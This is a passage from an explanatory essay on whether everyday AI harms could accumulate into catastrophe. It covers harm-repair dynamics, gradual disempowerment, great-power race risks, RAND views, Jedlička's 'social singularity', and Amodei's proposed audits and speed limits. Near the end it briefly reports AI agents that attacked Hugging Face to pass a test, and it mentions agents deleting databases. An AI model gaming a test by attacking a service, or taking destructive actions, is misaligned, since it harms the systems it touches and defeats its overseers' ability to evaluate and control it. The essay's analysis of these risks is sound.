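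Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair the damage as well as how much is done. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage a year, and society repairs half of all outstanding damage each year. The total settles at 20 units, or in general at *h*/*ρ*, where *h* is the new damage each year and *ρ* is the share that society repairs. If the damage also weakens institutions until they can repair only a tenth each year, the total climbs towards 100, even though AI does no more damage per year than before. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on this kind of loss of resilience. A thousand deleted databases won't bring down a society that can restore them, but they might do lasting damage if the courts, banks and newspapers that people rely on to recover were failing too.

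*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI system seizing it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and voters. As AI systems do more of the work, produce more of the culture and make more official decisions, these institutions need people less and slowly stop serving their interests.

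Failures by today's agents are poor evidence that handing work and decisions over to AI will lead to catastrophe, because that process doesn't require agents to fail. An agent that follows every instruction perfectly can still replace an employee or take over a decision from a civil servant. Failures might even slow the process down, if people who lose a database to an agent's mistake become less willing to delegate. Better evidence would be data on how much organisations delegate to AI and whether they can still do the work themselves.

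In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect present harms to extinction more directly. They argue that AI can make other existential risks more likely without ever becoming as intelligent as people. For example, a race between countries to develop AI could make cooperation harder and raise the chance of a war between great powers, which might then use nuclear or biological weapons. The argument is fairly easy to accept in principle because it assumes nothing about future AI abilities. But it would be extremely hard to measure how much a hacked company or a fake video adds to the chance of a nuclear war.

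Experts also disagree about whether accumulated harm would be permanent. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux compares AI to climate change and calls it a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" for the institutions people need to live meaningful lives. His colleague Jonathan Welburn fears a collapse in which a few owners hold all the wealth and make all the decisions. Welburn thinks this would be terrible and could harm several generations, but he doesn't consider it existential. He expects it to be temporary because people could still change the policies behind it.

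Jedlička's main objection to the gradual scenarios is that they leave out the people who would fight back. He finds that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that reduces them, so in their scenarios society slides towards disaster with little opposition. Borrowing from a history of military technology, he argues that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Some people are already refusing. Signal has updated its app to keep agents out of private chats, and residents in parts of the United States are protesting against data centres.

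This is a fair criticism of any scenario that assumes nobody will react, but opposition can also fail. People have known about climate change for decades, and global emissions have kept rising for most of that time. Jedlička also doesn't expect the reaction to AI to be peaceful or sensible. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but there could be serious conflict along the way.

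### Acting before the argument is settled

The harms of ordinary failures are reason enough to limit what an agent can delete, whether or not those failures are evidence of a coming catastrophe. People who fear a catastrophe have also proposed several measures that would reduce those harms. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could still want auditors, who might discover that a company's agents exceed their spending limits or that nobody is reading its security alerts.

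The speed limits, by contrast, make sense mainly to people who think very fast progress is dangerous. They could also lead to deaths by delaying useful discoveries. Amodei recognises this risk, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Agreeing about near-term harms therefore won't settle how fast AI companies should go.

The Live Science article dismisses the idea of an evil digital god and says we should worry more about incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives. That describes fairly well the agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass a test. Those same agents led Amodei to call for a slowdown. A sceptic and an alarmed chief executive can disagree about what such agents will become and still both want them to have fewer passwords, working monitors and someone on duty willing to switch them off.
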